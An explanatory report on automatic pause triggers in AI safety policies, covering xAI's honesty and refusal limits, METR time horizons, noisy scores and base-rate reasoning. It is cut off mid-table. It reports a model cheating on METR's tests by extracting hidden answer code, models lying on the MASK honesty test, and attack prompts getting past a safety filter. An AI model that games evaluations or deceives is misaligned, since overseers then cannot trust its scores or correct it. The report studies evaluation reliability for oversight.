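# False alarms and the cost of automatic pauses triggered by noisy AI risk indicators

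## What is an automatic pause trigger, and what counts as a false alarm?

An automatic pause trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to stop training or releasing a model when a test result crosses a threshold the developer set in advance. Frontier AI companies test their models for abilities and tendencies that could contribute to serious harm, such as giving useful advice on biological weapons, breaking into computer systems or being willing to deceive. Many have published safety policies that attach consequences to the results. Critics argue that the results are too unreliable to trigger pauses automatically. They expect that harmless models will set off the rule, people will stop taking it seriously, and the company will relax it before a dangerous model arrives.

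Nobody can directly observe how dangerous a model is, so developers measure a proxy, called a *risk indicator*, such as the share of questions on which the model lies. The *limit* is the value of the indicator that calls for a response. Under a *hard trigger*, crossing the limit starts that response without anyone making a new decision. The response can be mild, such as another round of tests, and a company can also keep full discretion over a drastic response by not using a hard trigger. An automatic pause requires both a hard trigger and a halt as the response, and few published rules combine the two.

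### What existing rules require

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, once had two unusually plain limits. xAI (2025), in the Risk Management Framework it issued that August, set them as "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. It also had to give dishonest answers to fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK, a public test that compares a model's statements under pressure to lie with the beliefs it reports when asked neutrally.

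Taken alone, these two limits are conditions for release. A model should meet both before it is released, but they don't require xAI to stop training one that doesn't. A clause near the end of the document loosens the release condition by allowing that the benefits of a deployment might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI (2025) kept both limits and the clause when it reissued the policy in December as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

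xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the August framework, reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, which exceeds the framework's honesty limit. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that the result posed no "serious concerns" because the model was meant for coding and unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant. The card doesn't mention the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, correctly notes that the limit had no exception for a model's intended use, though the balancing clause elsewhere in the framework left xAI room to make one.

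xAI has since dropped both numbers. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to proceed only if it finds the risks "acceptable". It decides this by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. On paper, this promise is broader than the old one because it covers development as well as release, but no score automatically triggers a response. If an assessment is worrying, xAI may restrict access, add controls or reassess the model.

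Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, reportedly promised to halt development if its dangerous-capability tests were not ready in time. Such a halt would require no evidence that the model is dangerous, only that the tests are not ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a related condition, under which developers halt if worrying capabilities emerge before suitable protections can be in place. Anthropic's central pledge also required halting if the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards before training a system, but the company scrapped that pledge in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

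Crossing a limit usually has a milder consequence than a halt. In another edition of its comparison, which covers twelve companies, METR describes capability thresholds as levels that "require new robust mitigations". Similarly, under a template METR published for developers behind the frontier, a company whose models exceed the lowest tier must test them more thoroughly and, depending on the results, strengthen its safeguards. Companies can also put safeguards in place because they cannot rule out a danger, which is called *precautionary activation*. If the model is harmless, the safeguard is unnecessary, but that may be a much smaller loss than an unnecessary halt.

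Proposals from outside the companies come closer to a true automatic pause. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, another LessWrong post, proposes that developers halt once an independent body determines that METR's 50 percent time horizon has crossed two months. This time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would work on it, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The proposal responds to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which the post criticizes as too permissive, impossible to measure and containing a built-in loophole.

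The most detailed scheme dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and withholds related research.
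3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the failed model, investigates the cause, makes the model safer and adds controls.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

This pause starts automatically, but ending it requires a decision. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming might be higher than the standard for pausing, with harder and more varied tests, and they expect that whoever decides will need discretion. They describe four ways to run the scheme: public pressure alone, a contract among developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. They write that the limit should be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but that it must not let dangerous models through. They do not say where the limit should lie or how to balance these two aims.

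### Four outcomes and three rates

In this section, an alarm is a result over the limit, and a dangerous model is one that can actually cause the harm the limit guards against. Every tested model therefore falls into one of four cells. The counts here are invented and add up to 100 models.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm (8) | False alarm (9) |
| **No alarm** | Missed danger (2) | Correct silence (81) |

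The *base rate* is the share of tested models that are dangerous, here 10 out of 100. The *false-alarm rate* (in statistics, the false-positive rate) is the probability that a harmless model crosses the limit, here 9 out of 90, or 10 percent. The *detection rate* (sensitivity) is the probability that a dangerous model crosses it, 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The *share of true alarms* (positive predictive value) is the proportion of alarms set off by dangerous models, 8 out of 17, or about 47 percent. People easily confuse the last three. More than half of the alarms in this example are false, even though only one harmless model in ten sets one off.

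A *spurious pause* is a halt that a hard trigger causes in response to a false alarm. Engineers call the same event a *spurious trip* in plants with automatic shutdown systems. An alarm can also occur without a pause, as it did with Grok Code Fast 1. The alarm was false if the model's dishonesty was harmless in a coding tool, but if the dishonesty was harmful, xAI failed to respond to a true alarm.

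Outsiders cannot easily tell which, and this problem is general. Anyone can use a published score to place a model in the upper or lower row of the table, but choosing the left or right column requires knowing whether the danger was real. A successful pause removes some of the evidence by preventing the harm, so a true alarm can look like a false one for years.

### Three kinds of unwanted alarm

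*Measurement error* is the gap between the score a developer observes and the score that unlimited, faultless testing would give. Part of it is chance, which can be reduced by asking more questions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports MASK dishonesty rates of 0.49 with reasoning on and 0.46 with it off, on 1,000 questions, against a limit of 0.50. If the true rate with reasoning on was 0.49 and the questions behave like independent draws, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and a new set of 1,000 questions would put the same model at or over the limit about one time in four. Measurement error also comes from mistakes, which can be reduced by checking the test. In the same card, xAI disclosed that the refusal results in its earlier cards came from English prompts alone, although the test was multilingual.

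A related problem arises when a rule doesn't specify the test conditions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a MASK dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without. With an added instruction to be truthful, which xAI did not include in the deployed system prompt, the rates fell to 0.21 and 0.54. All four figures could be correct, since each describes the model in a different configuration. But two fall on each side of the limit, and the framework did not specify which configuration counted.

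The limit on restricted queries had a similar gap. In the Grok 4.1 card, the filter meant to block such queries missed 3 percent of the biology prompts, and 20 percent when the prompts included an attack designed to get past it. If those prompts are representative of the set behind the 1-in-20 limit, the filter met the limit only if attacks didn't count. Tests also change over time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows a dishonesty rate of 0.27, down from Grok 4's 0.43, but on a "modified version" of MASK, so it is hard to know how much of the drop reflects a more honest model.

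*Proxy error* is the gap between what a test measures and the danger it is meant to indicate, and it remains even when the score is exact. Chance cannot explain Grok Code Fast 1's score of 71.9 percent, because it is 22 points over the limit and the standard error on 1,000 questions would be under 2 points. xAI's defence was in effect a claim of proxy error, that lying in a conversational test is weak evidence of the risk from a coding tool. AI Lab Watch, the newsletter that carried the same critique of the framework, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI that pursues aims its makers never intended, with disastrous results. If so, whether a model met the limit showed little about its safety. Reducing proxy error requires a better test, because repeating the same one leaves the gap in place.

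An *early alarm* comes from a model that is not yet dangerous but whose successors soon will be. It is false when it occurs but may look prudent a year later, so whether it counts as a false alarm depends on the period being measured. Alaga and Schuett had this case in mind when they discussed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. They argued that warnings may be justified even if existing models pose no catastrophic risk, because society has to prepare for the next generation. Any rule with a safety margin will produce some early alarms on purpose, so counting them simply as errors overstates how badly the rule performs.

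### Why fix the response in advance

A developer that waits for a score before deciding what the score means will decide at a bad moment. It has already paid for the training run, customers may be expecting the release, and a rival may be about to launch. These pressures give the people deciding a motive to doubt a bad result, and if the test is noisy, they can blame the noise. This is motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its implications. As an example of the commercial pressure behind it, Alaga and Schuett note that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

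xAI's reason for discounting the Grok Code Fast 1 score may have been sound. The trouble is that the reason and the failing score appeared together, which leaves an outsider unable to tell a principled exception from a convenient one. Had xAI written an exemption for coding models into the August framework, the release would have complied with the rule and few people could have complained about it.

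Committing in advance also has practical benefits. A developer that knows a failed test will stop its work has a motive to invest in safety beforehand. It can also plan for the interruption, for example by lining up other projects for the idle computers and avoiding firm release dates. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The respondents did not have to agree on what "sufficiently" means, but a limit has to define it.

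None of this makes a promise binding. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy, as xAI did, and even a party to a contract can sometimes pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett also concede that the benefits they expect from coordinated pausing rest on "abstract plausibility considerations" and have no empirical support yet.

### The argument against, in five links

The case against automatic pauses grants that motivated reasoning is a danger, and holds that a rigid rule will fail for other reasons. It runs as a chain:

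1. Scores are noisy. Measurement error and proxy error are large compared with the distance between a typical model and the limit.
2. Hard triggers therefore fire needlessly. With nobody entitled to overrule a bad reading, each false alarm becomes a spurious pause.
3. Needless pauses are costly. Alaga and Schuett reckon that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, along with its market position. Under their scheme one false alarm would stop similar work at every participating company.
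4. People stop responding. After enough alarms that required no action they react slowly or not at all, a pattern known as *alarm fatigue*. Alaga and Schuett list this among the possible harms of their own proposal, under the heading "Wolf cries".
5. The company loosens its limits, and the dangerous model then arrives under a rule too weak to stop it.

Each link is a factual claim that can be tested separately. Testing the same model repeatedly shows how noisy a score is. How often a trigger fires needlessly can partly be calculated, and depends on where the limit is set and whether a second test must confirm the first. The cost of a pause is an economic question, and must be weighed against the harm from a missed danger. Hospitals and industrial plants have used unreliable alarms for decades and have records of how their staff responded.

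The last link needs particular care because companies can loosen limits for reasons unrelated to false alarms, such as competition. xAI's case fits the critics' argument poorly. Its published documents record no pause under either limit, so needless pauses can hardly explain why both limits disappeared.

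## How noisy are the scores that would trigger a pause?

The critics' first claim is that errors in a score are large compared with the distance between a typical model's score and the limit. This is truer of some tests than others. Errors can come from too few questions, chance variation in the model's replies, the prompts, the grader, the computers that run the test, or faulty questions. Developers can easily reduce some of these errors, but others remain however long the test is.

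### The number of questions

A test contains only some of the questions it could contain, so its score is an estimate. If a model gives the unwanted answer with probability *p* and the test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The score typically lands about this far from *p*. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

A hypothetical model that truly answers 3 percent of forbidden questions can still cross a 5 percent limit, like the one xAI once used, by chance. If the questions are independent, a 200-question test has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, and the model crosses the limit (by answering 10 or more) about 8 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, and the model crosses the limit less than 0.1 percent of the time. The longer test also misses fewer bad models.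 A model that truly answers 7 percent would stay under the limit about 10 percent of the time with 200 questions, but less than 1 percent with 1,000.

A shortage of questions is therefore a weak objection to a hard trigger when questions are cheap, since writing 800 more should cost far less than a needless pause. The objection is stronger when a model's true rate is almost exactly at the limit, as Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate may have been, because even 1,000 questions then leave it unclear whether the model exceeds the limit. It is also stronger when each question is a long task that takes experts days to build and check, because the test can then include only a couple of hundred.

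The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If a developer makes 1,000 questions by writing five versions of each of 200 questions, the model will tend to treat all five versions alike, and the test will provide less information than 1,000 independent questions would.

### Running the same test again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass a question once and fail it the next time. One remedy is to run the test several times and average the scores. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's automatic checker marked all 15,840 programs.

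The variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts. With *N* problems and *R* runs of each, the variance is (*B* + *W*/*R*)/*N*, where *B* measures how much the model's chance of success differs from problem to problem and *W* is the average run-to-run variance on a single problem. With one run per problem, *B* + *W* equals *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, which matches the earlier formula. More runs per problem shrink only *W*/*R*, so the developer needs more problems to reduce the part that comes from *B*.

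In these data, *B* was much the larger part. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the model that gained most. Most problems were either easy for a model or too hard for it. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80 percent of problems. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports a milder version of the same pattern in longer tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a system built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

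Counting repeated runs as new questions can therefore make a score look much more certain than it is. Suppose the developer in the invented example asks 200 forbidden questions five times each and reports 1,000 replies. If those questions behaved like the coding problems, the 1,000 replies would contain about as much information as replies to 250 independent questions. The harmless model would then cross the limit a few percent of the time, instead of the less than 0.1 percent expected with 1,000 independent questions.

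How much this matters depends on what the rule covers. xAI wrote its limit on restricted queries for one internal set of questions, so the choice of questions adds no error when checking whether a model complies, and repeated runs can remove nearly all the remaining doubt. But the danger concerns every question that a malicious user might ask, and a different set of 200 could give a different answer. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling all the runs into one interval makes it about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

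Their figures come from one benchmark with a fairly low randomness setting. With more randomness, *W* would be larger and repetition would help more. But turning the randomness off doesn't necessarily remove the variation. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each test configuration 30 times, across six tasks ranging from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. Scores still varied when the model was set to always choose the most likely next word, sometimes more than at a higher setting. On one question-answering task, the best of ten methods for prompting a model to reason beat its nearest rival in only 77 percent of head-to-head runs. The best model beat its nearest rival in 88 percent.

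Ranking models with similar scores is harder than checking whether one model exceeds a limit, because its score may be far from the limit. But a score near the limit is about as hard to judge, and a single run may put it on either side. A rule should therefore state how many runs count and how to combine them, since each separate check is another chance for a false alarm.

### Prompts, graders and computers

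Many safety tests produce too many replies for people to read, so a second language model grades them. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) examined how much the choice of grader matters. In one application, four models gave 141 replies to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons. Three language models graded the replies using several wordings of the grading instructions.

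Differences between graders accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in the average score. Graders' disagreements about particular replies added 16.7 percent, and their different reactions to the wording added 12.4 percent. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5 percent. Most replies were plainly safe. The disagreement came from the roughly 6 percent that were borderline, where graders differed on whether a refusal was good enough.

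Standard errors that ignore variation from graders and prompts are too small. In the safety application and another on political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard error was 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected one, so the corrected error was about two to three times as large. Adding questions to the test doesn't solve the problem. In simulations, the usual confidence intervals became less reliable as the test grew, because they narrowed while the error from graders and prompts stayed the same size.

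If the grader wrongly marks 2.5 percent of refusals as answers, the invented model with a true rate of 3 percent has an expected score of about 5.4 percent. It then usually fails, even though it is harmless. A longer test makes this false alarm more likely, because it reduces random variation in the score without correcting the grader's errors.

Using several graders reduces the noise, and the first few reduce it most. Messing projected that three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error of the safety test by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. A developer can also name the grader and the prompts in the rule, so that two people who apply it get nearly the same result, though both will be wrong if the grader is biased.

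The effect of prompt wording on a model's score varies widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 percent. But Messing cites earlier work in which changing only the format moved accuracy by up to 76 points. A developer can't know how much wording or format affects a score without trying several versions of the prompt.

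The same model with the same prompts can also score differently on different computers. Small differences in how machines do arithmetic can change one word of a reply, which may change everything after it. Messing cites a measurement of standard deviations of up to nine percentage points from this source, even with the randomness turned off. That worst case is several times the 1.6-point standard error that 1,000 questions gave for Grok 4.1, so a developer who leaves this source out may badly understate the uncertainty.

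Coding test scores also depend on the machines because the tests usually have time limits. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 7.3 percent of runs failed because the program took too long, and LeetCode's timing can differ between two submissions of identical code. The risk is greater for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through many steps. METR reports that it often has to restart its tests because the equipment breaks or a task needs fixing. It also has to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and check that each model could write enough text to finish. A poor choice makes a capable model look weak, so this kind of error can hide a danger as easily as cause a false alarm.

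### Testing a two-month limit

The proposal to halt when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months lets us test the critics' claim on a real indicator. Two months is the time a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept, or about 350 hours at 40 hours a week.

To find a model's horizon, METR has it attempt each of about 230 software tasks several times. METR also times skilled people on the tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then fits a curve, which METR (2026) explained in a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions. The curve gives the model's probability of success on a task that takes a skilled person time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). The horizon is *h*, the task length at which this probability is one half, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

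None of the tasks in that set was longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that the set gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. A limit of 350 hours is more than 20 times that 16-hour mark. With those tasks, METR could report that a model had crossed the limit only by extending the curve far beyond the longest task.

Even well inside that range, the estimates are rough. METR put the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The intervals widen near the edge of the range. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee also quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

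Testing on more tasks would reduce the noise. When METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the rest. Its March analysis suggests that about 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take 4.

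#### How the calculation changes the reading

METR also found a mistake in its own method. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated their horizons. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Under a hard trigger, a correction of that size could move a model back below the threshold after the pause had begun.

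Reasonable analysis choices can change the scores more than mistakes do. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. METR also tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Most of these changes stay within the published intervals only because the intervals are so wide.

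METR found that a model's measured time horizon can fall when the model does better on easy tasks, which is a particular problem for a halt rule. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and pushed its far end outward, so removing them made the curve steeper. A developer could therefore lower a strong model's score by making it more reliable at easy tasks, without reducing its ability on hard ones.

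Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Without that assumption, Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks only go up to 30 hours, so the results can't show whether the pattern changes again before 350 hours.

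#### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test or use methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

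| Model and treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

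According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, which is close to the two-month limit. The usual scoring puts the model far below the limit. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated gives an interval that contains the limit and extends to more than five years of work. Counting those attempts as successes gives only a lower bound, so the model's time horizon could be above or below the limit.

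Each treatment is defensible. When a model steals the answer, it remains unclear whether it could have done the task, and finding the hidden answer may itself take skill. A halt rule would have to specify the treatment in advance, because the choice changes the result by a factor of more than 20. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That expert judgment may well be right, but an automatic trigger would have needed a number.

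#### Early alarms and weak proxies

Because horizons grow exponentially, even a large error in a measured horizon can change the date of a pause fairly little. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for recent models, though horizons grew more slowly in earlier years. At the recent pace, a reading twice the true value would trigger a pause four months early, and the mistake that METR corrected in March would have triggered one little more than a month early. The whole interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress, and the gap between the lowest and highest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol covers at least 18. If the trend continues, most false crossings would be early alarms, though the pauses could still be expensive.

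METR has since tried to extend the range of its measurements. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations of public models. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks bring the measurements closer to a two-month limit, but if their lengths are again estimates, the uncertainty about human times remains.

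The models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon based on software tasks would not show this weakness.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already very large. Naam used figures from inside two AI companies to estimate the length of real task at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. After an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The comparison is indirect, because METR had not measured those horizons and Naam inferred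 them from a general index of capability. Some gap is to be expected, though, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and the people it times know less about the work than those who do it every day.

If Naam is right, a halt triggered at a task length of two months would come while models still failed at much shorter pieces of real research. This would be proxy error, which critics also see in the use of biology tests to measure the ability to make a weapon. Testing models on longer tasks of the same tidy kind would not remove this error.

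### Faulty test items

Some of the cheating that METR looks for is possible only because a task has a bug. Other faults can distort a score without any cheating, such as a wrong answer in the key to a mathematics problem or an automatic check that rejects correct solutions to a programming problem. Auditors have found many faulty items in SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems.

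Faults of this kind lower a capability score, so they are more likely to hide a danger than to cause a false alarm. Suppose a rule requires a halt when a model solves 80 percent of a set of problems, but one problem in ten rejects every correct solution. A model that can really solve 85 percent, with its successes spread evenly over the set, will score about 76.5 percent, below the threshold. Running the test a hundred times will produce a narrow interval around that score, making the wrong result look reliable.

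Other faults raise the score. Zhou and colleagues note that LeetCode's hidden checks are not exhaustive and may accept incorrect programs, and the team had no additional checks to estimate how often this happens. Faulty items matter most when a limit is close to 100 percent, because a few of them can keep even a perfect model below it. METR does not report horizons at 99 percent success partly because broken tasks would affect them so much.

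The fix is to inspect the items and repair or remove the bad ones. In the example, that would raise the model's score from 76.5 to 85 percent and trigger the halt, although the model had not changed. The developer would then have to decide, already knowing the result, whether the old limit still applied to the repaired test.

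## When one score crosses the limit, how likely is the alarm to be false?

When a model crosses a limit, its developer needs to know how likely the model is to be dangerous. That probability is the share of alarms that are true, and it can be low even when the false-alarm rate is low. If nearly all models are harmless, the small fraction of harmless models that cross the limit by mistake can outnumber the dangerous models that the test catches.

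### Bayes' rule

To find the share of true alarms with Bayes' rule, multiply the detection rate by the proportion of models that are dangerous, and the false-alarm rate by the proportion that are harmless. Then divide the first product by the sum of the two. If *π* is the base rate, *s* the detection rate and *q* the false-alarm rate, then

share of true alarms = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*q*)

Suppose that 1 model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test sets off the alarm for 90 percent of dangerous models and 8 percent of harmless ones, roughly as in the invented 200-question test described earlier. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and 45 of those set off the alarm. So do 76 of the 950 harmless models. That means 76 of the 121 alarms, or about 63 percent, are false. If half the models were dangerous, the same test would produce 450 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about 8 percent of alarms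 would be false.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by *s*/*q*, here about 11, whatever the odds were before. A result under the limit multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*), here about 0.11. An alarm can therefore be informative even when it is probably false. In the first example, it raised the probability of danger from 5 to 37 percent. Whether 37 percent justifies a halt depends on how much harm a needless halt would do compared with a missed danger.

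Medical screening has the same problem. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe screening a company's employees for HIV when about 3 in 1,000 are infected. Even for employees who tested positive on both a screening test and a more accurate confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 13 percent, so six out of seven of them did not have the virus.

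Researchers often publish a test's detection and false-alarm rates without the share of its alarms that are true. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) suggests that this is partly because detection and false-alarm rates are easier to measure. A researcher can estimate them by testing people already known to be ill or healthy, but the share of alarms that are true also depends on how common the illness is among the people who will take the test.

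### Nobody knows the base rate

Nobody knows the base rate for frontier AI models, meaning how common the danger is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities of harm. Past models are also a poor guide, since each generation is more capable than the last. In the next table, the test stays the same and only the base rate changes.

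| Share of models that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are true | Share of results under the limit that hide a danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 20 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 56% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 4 | 79% | 3.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 92% | 10% |

With this test, most alarms are false only if fewer than about 1 model in 12 is dangerous. A prediction that most pauses will be false alarms therefore depends on how many models are dangerous, as well as on how noisy the scores are. Even if it is right for today's models, it may be wrong in two years.

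The table also shows why a run of false alarms is weak evidence about the next one. If the base rate rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4 as models improve, an alarm goes from probably false to probably true, even though the test and the limit haven't changed. People who learned from the early alarms to ignore the test would then be ignoring alarms that are probably true.

### Moving the limit

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the limit, at the risk of missing more real problems. Signal detection theory describes this tradeoff. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox developed the theory in 1954 to detect electronic signals in noise, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it.

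The theory represents the evidence as a number with two overlapping distributions. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with pressure in the eye, which is usually higher in people with glaucoma. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will wrongly diagnose some healthy eyes and miss the diseased eyes with readings below 30. Raising the limit to 35 would lead to fewer wrong diagnoses but more missed cases.

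The 200-question test works the same way, with true rates of 3 percent for a harmless model and 7 percent for a dangerous one. The table shows the results at different limits when 1 model in 20 is dangerous.

| Number of answers that triggers the alarm | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 200 | 25% | 97% | 17% |
| 10 of 200 | 8% | 90% | 37% |
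| 13 of 200 | 0.8% | 65% | 81% |
| 50 of 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99% | over 98% |

Raising the limit from 10 answers to 13 eliminates 90 percent of the false alarms, but the test then misses 35 percent of dangerous models instead of 10 percent. Only the longer test reduces both false alarms and misses, because it narrows the two score distributions until they barely overlap.

A longer test doesn't reduce proxy error, so the developer needs better evidence. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists rated each mammogram on a checklist of features and received a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, their detection rate rose from 67 to 80 percent. With a stricter limit, they could instead have kept a 67 percent detection rate and cut the false-alarm rate to 8 percent.

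#### Where the limit should lie

The best limit depends on the base rate, *π*. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should sound the alarm when a score is at least (1 − *π*)/*π* times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. In the invented test, this puts the limit at 13 answers when 1 model in 20 is dangerous and at 10 when half are. If a missed danger is worse than a needless pause, both limits should be lower.

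So the limit should become stricter as danger becomes more likely, not looser as critics expect. HIV testing is a warning against keeping a limit fixed. Manufacturers chose limits for their tests to screen donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the same tests to diagnose people. Infection rates in the groups tested ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000, so with equal costs, the strength of evidence required for a positive result should have varied by a factor of about 3,000.

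When the limit is left to individual judgement, false alarm rates can vary widely. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks like those that form in aircraft wings. Swets and colleagues report that some technicians raised almost no false alarms, while others flagged nearly every sound specimen. Differences in skill between bases explain part of the variation, but the technicians clearly had no shared standard for how much evidence should count as a crack. A fixed limit would at least have made their errors more consistent.

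### When a clean result hides a danger

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict test can lead to unnecessary restrictions and a loss of trust, while one that misses a dangerous capability can lead a developer to take serious risks. The critics focus on the first error, but the second is especially likely when the harmful behaviour is rare.

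Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how likely a model that sometimes gives harmful replies is to give none during a test. If each prompt independently draws out a harmful reply with probability *p*, the probability of no harmful replies to *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur calls this the probability of *false certification*. The table applies the formula to four public test sets.

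| Test set | Prompts | True harm rate 1% | True harm rate 0.1% | True harm rate 0.01% |
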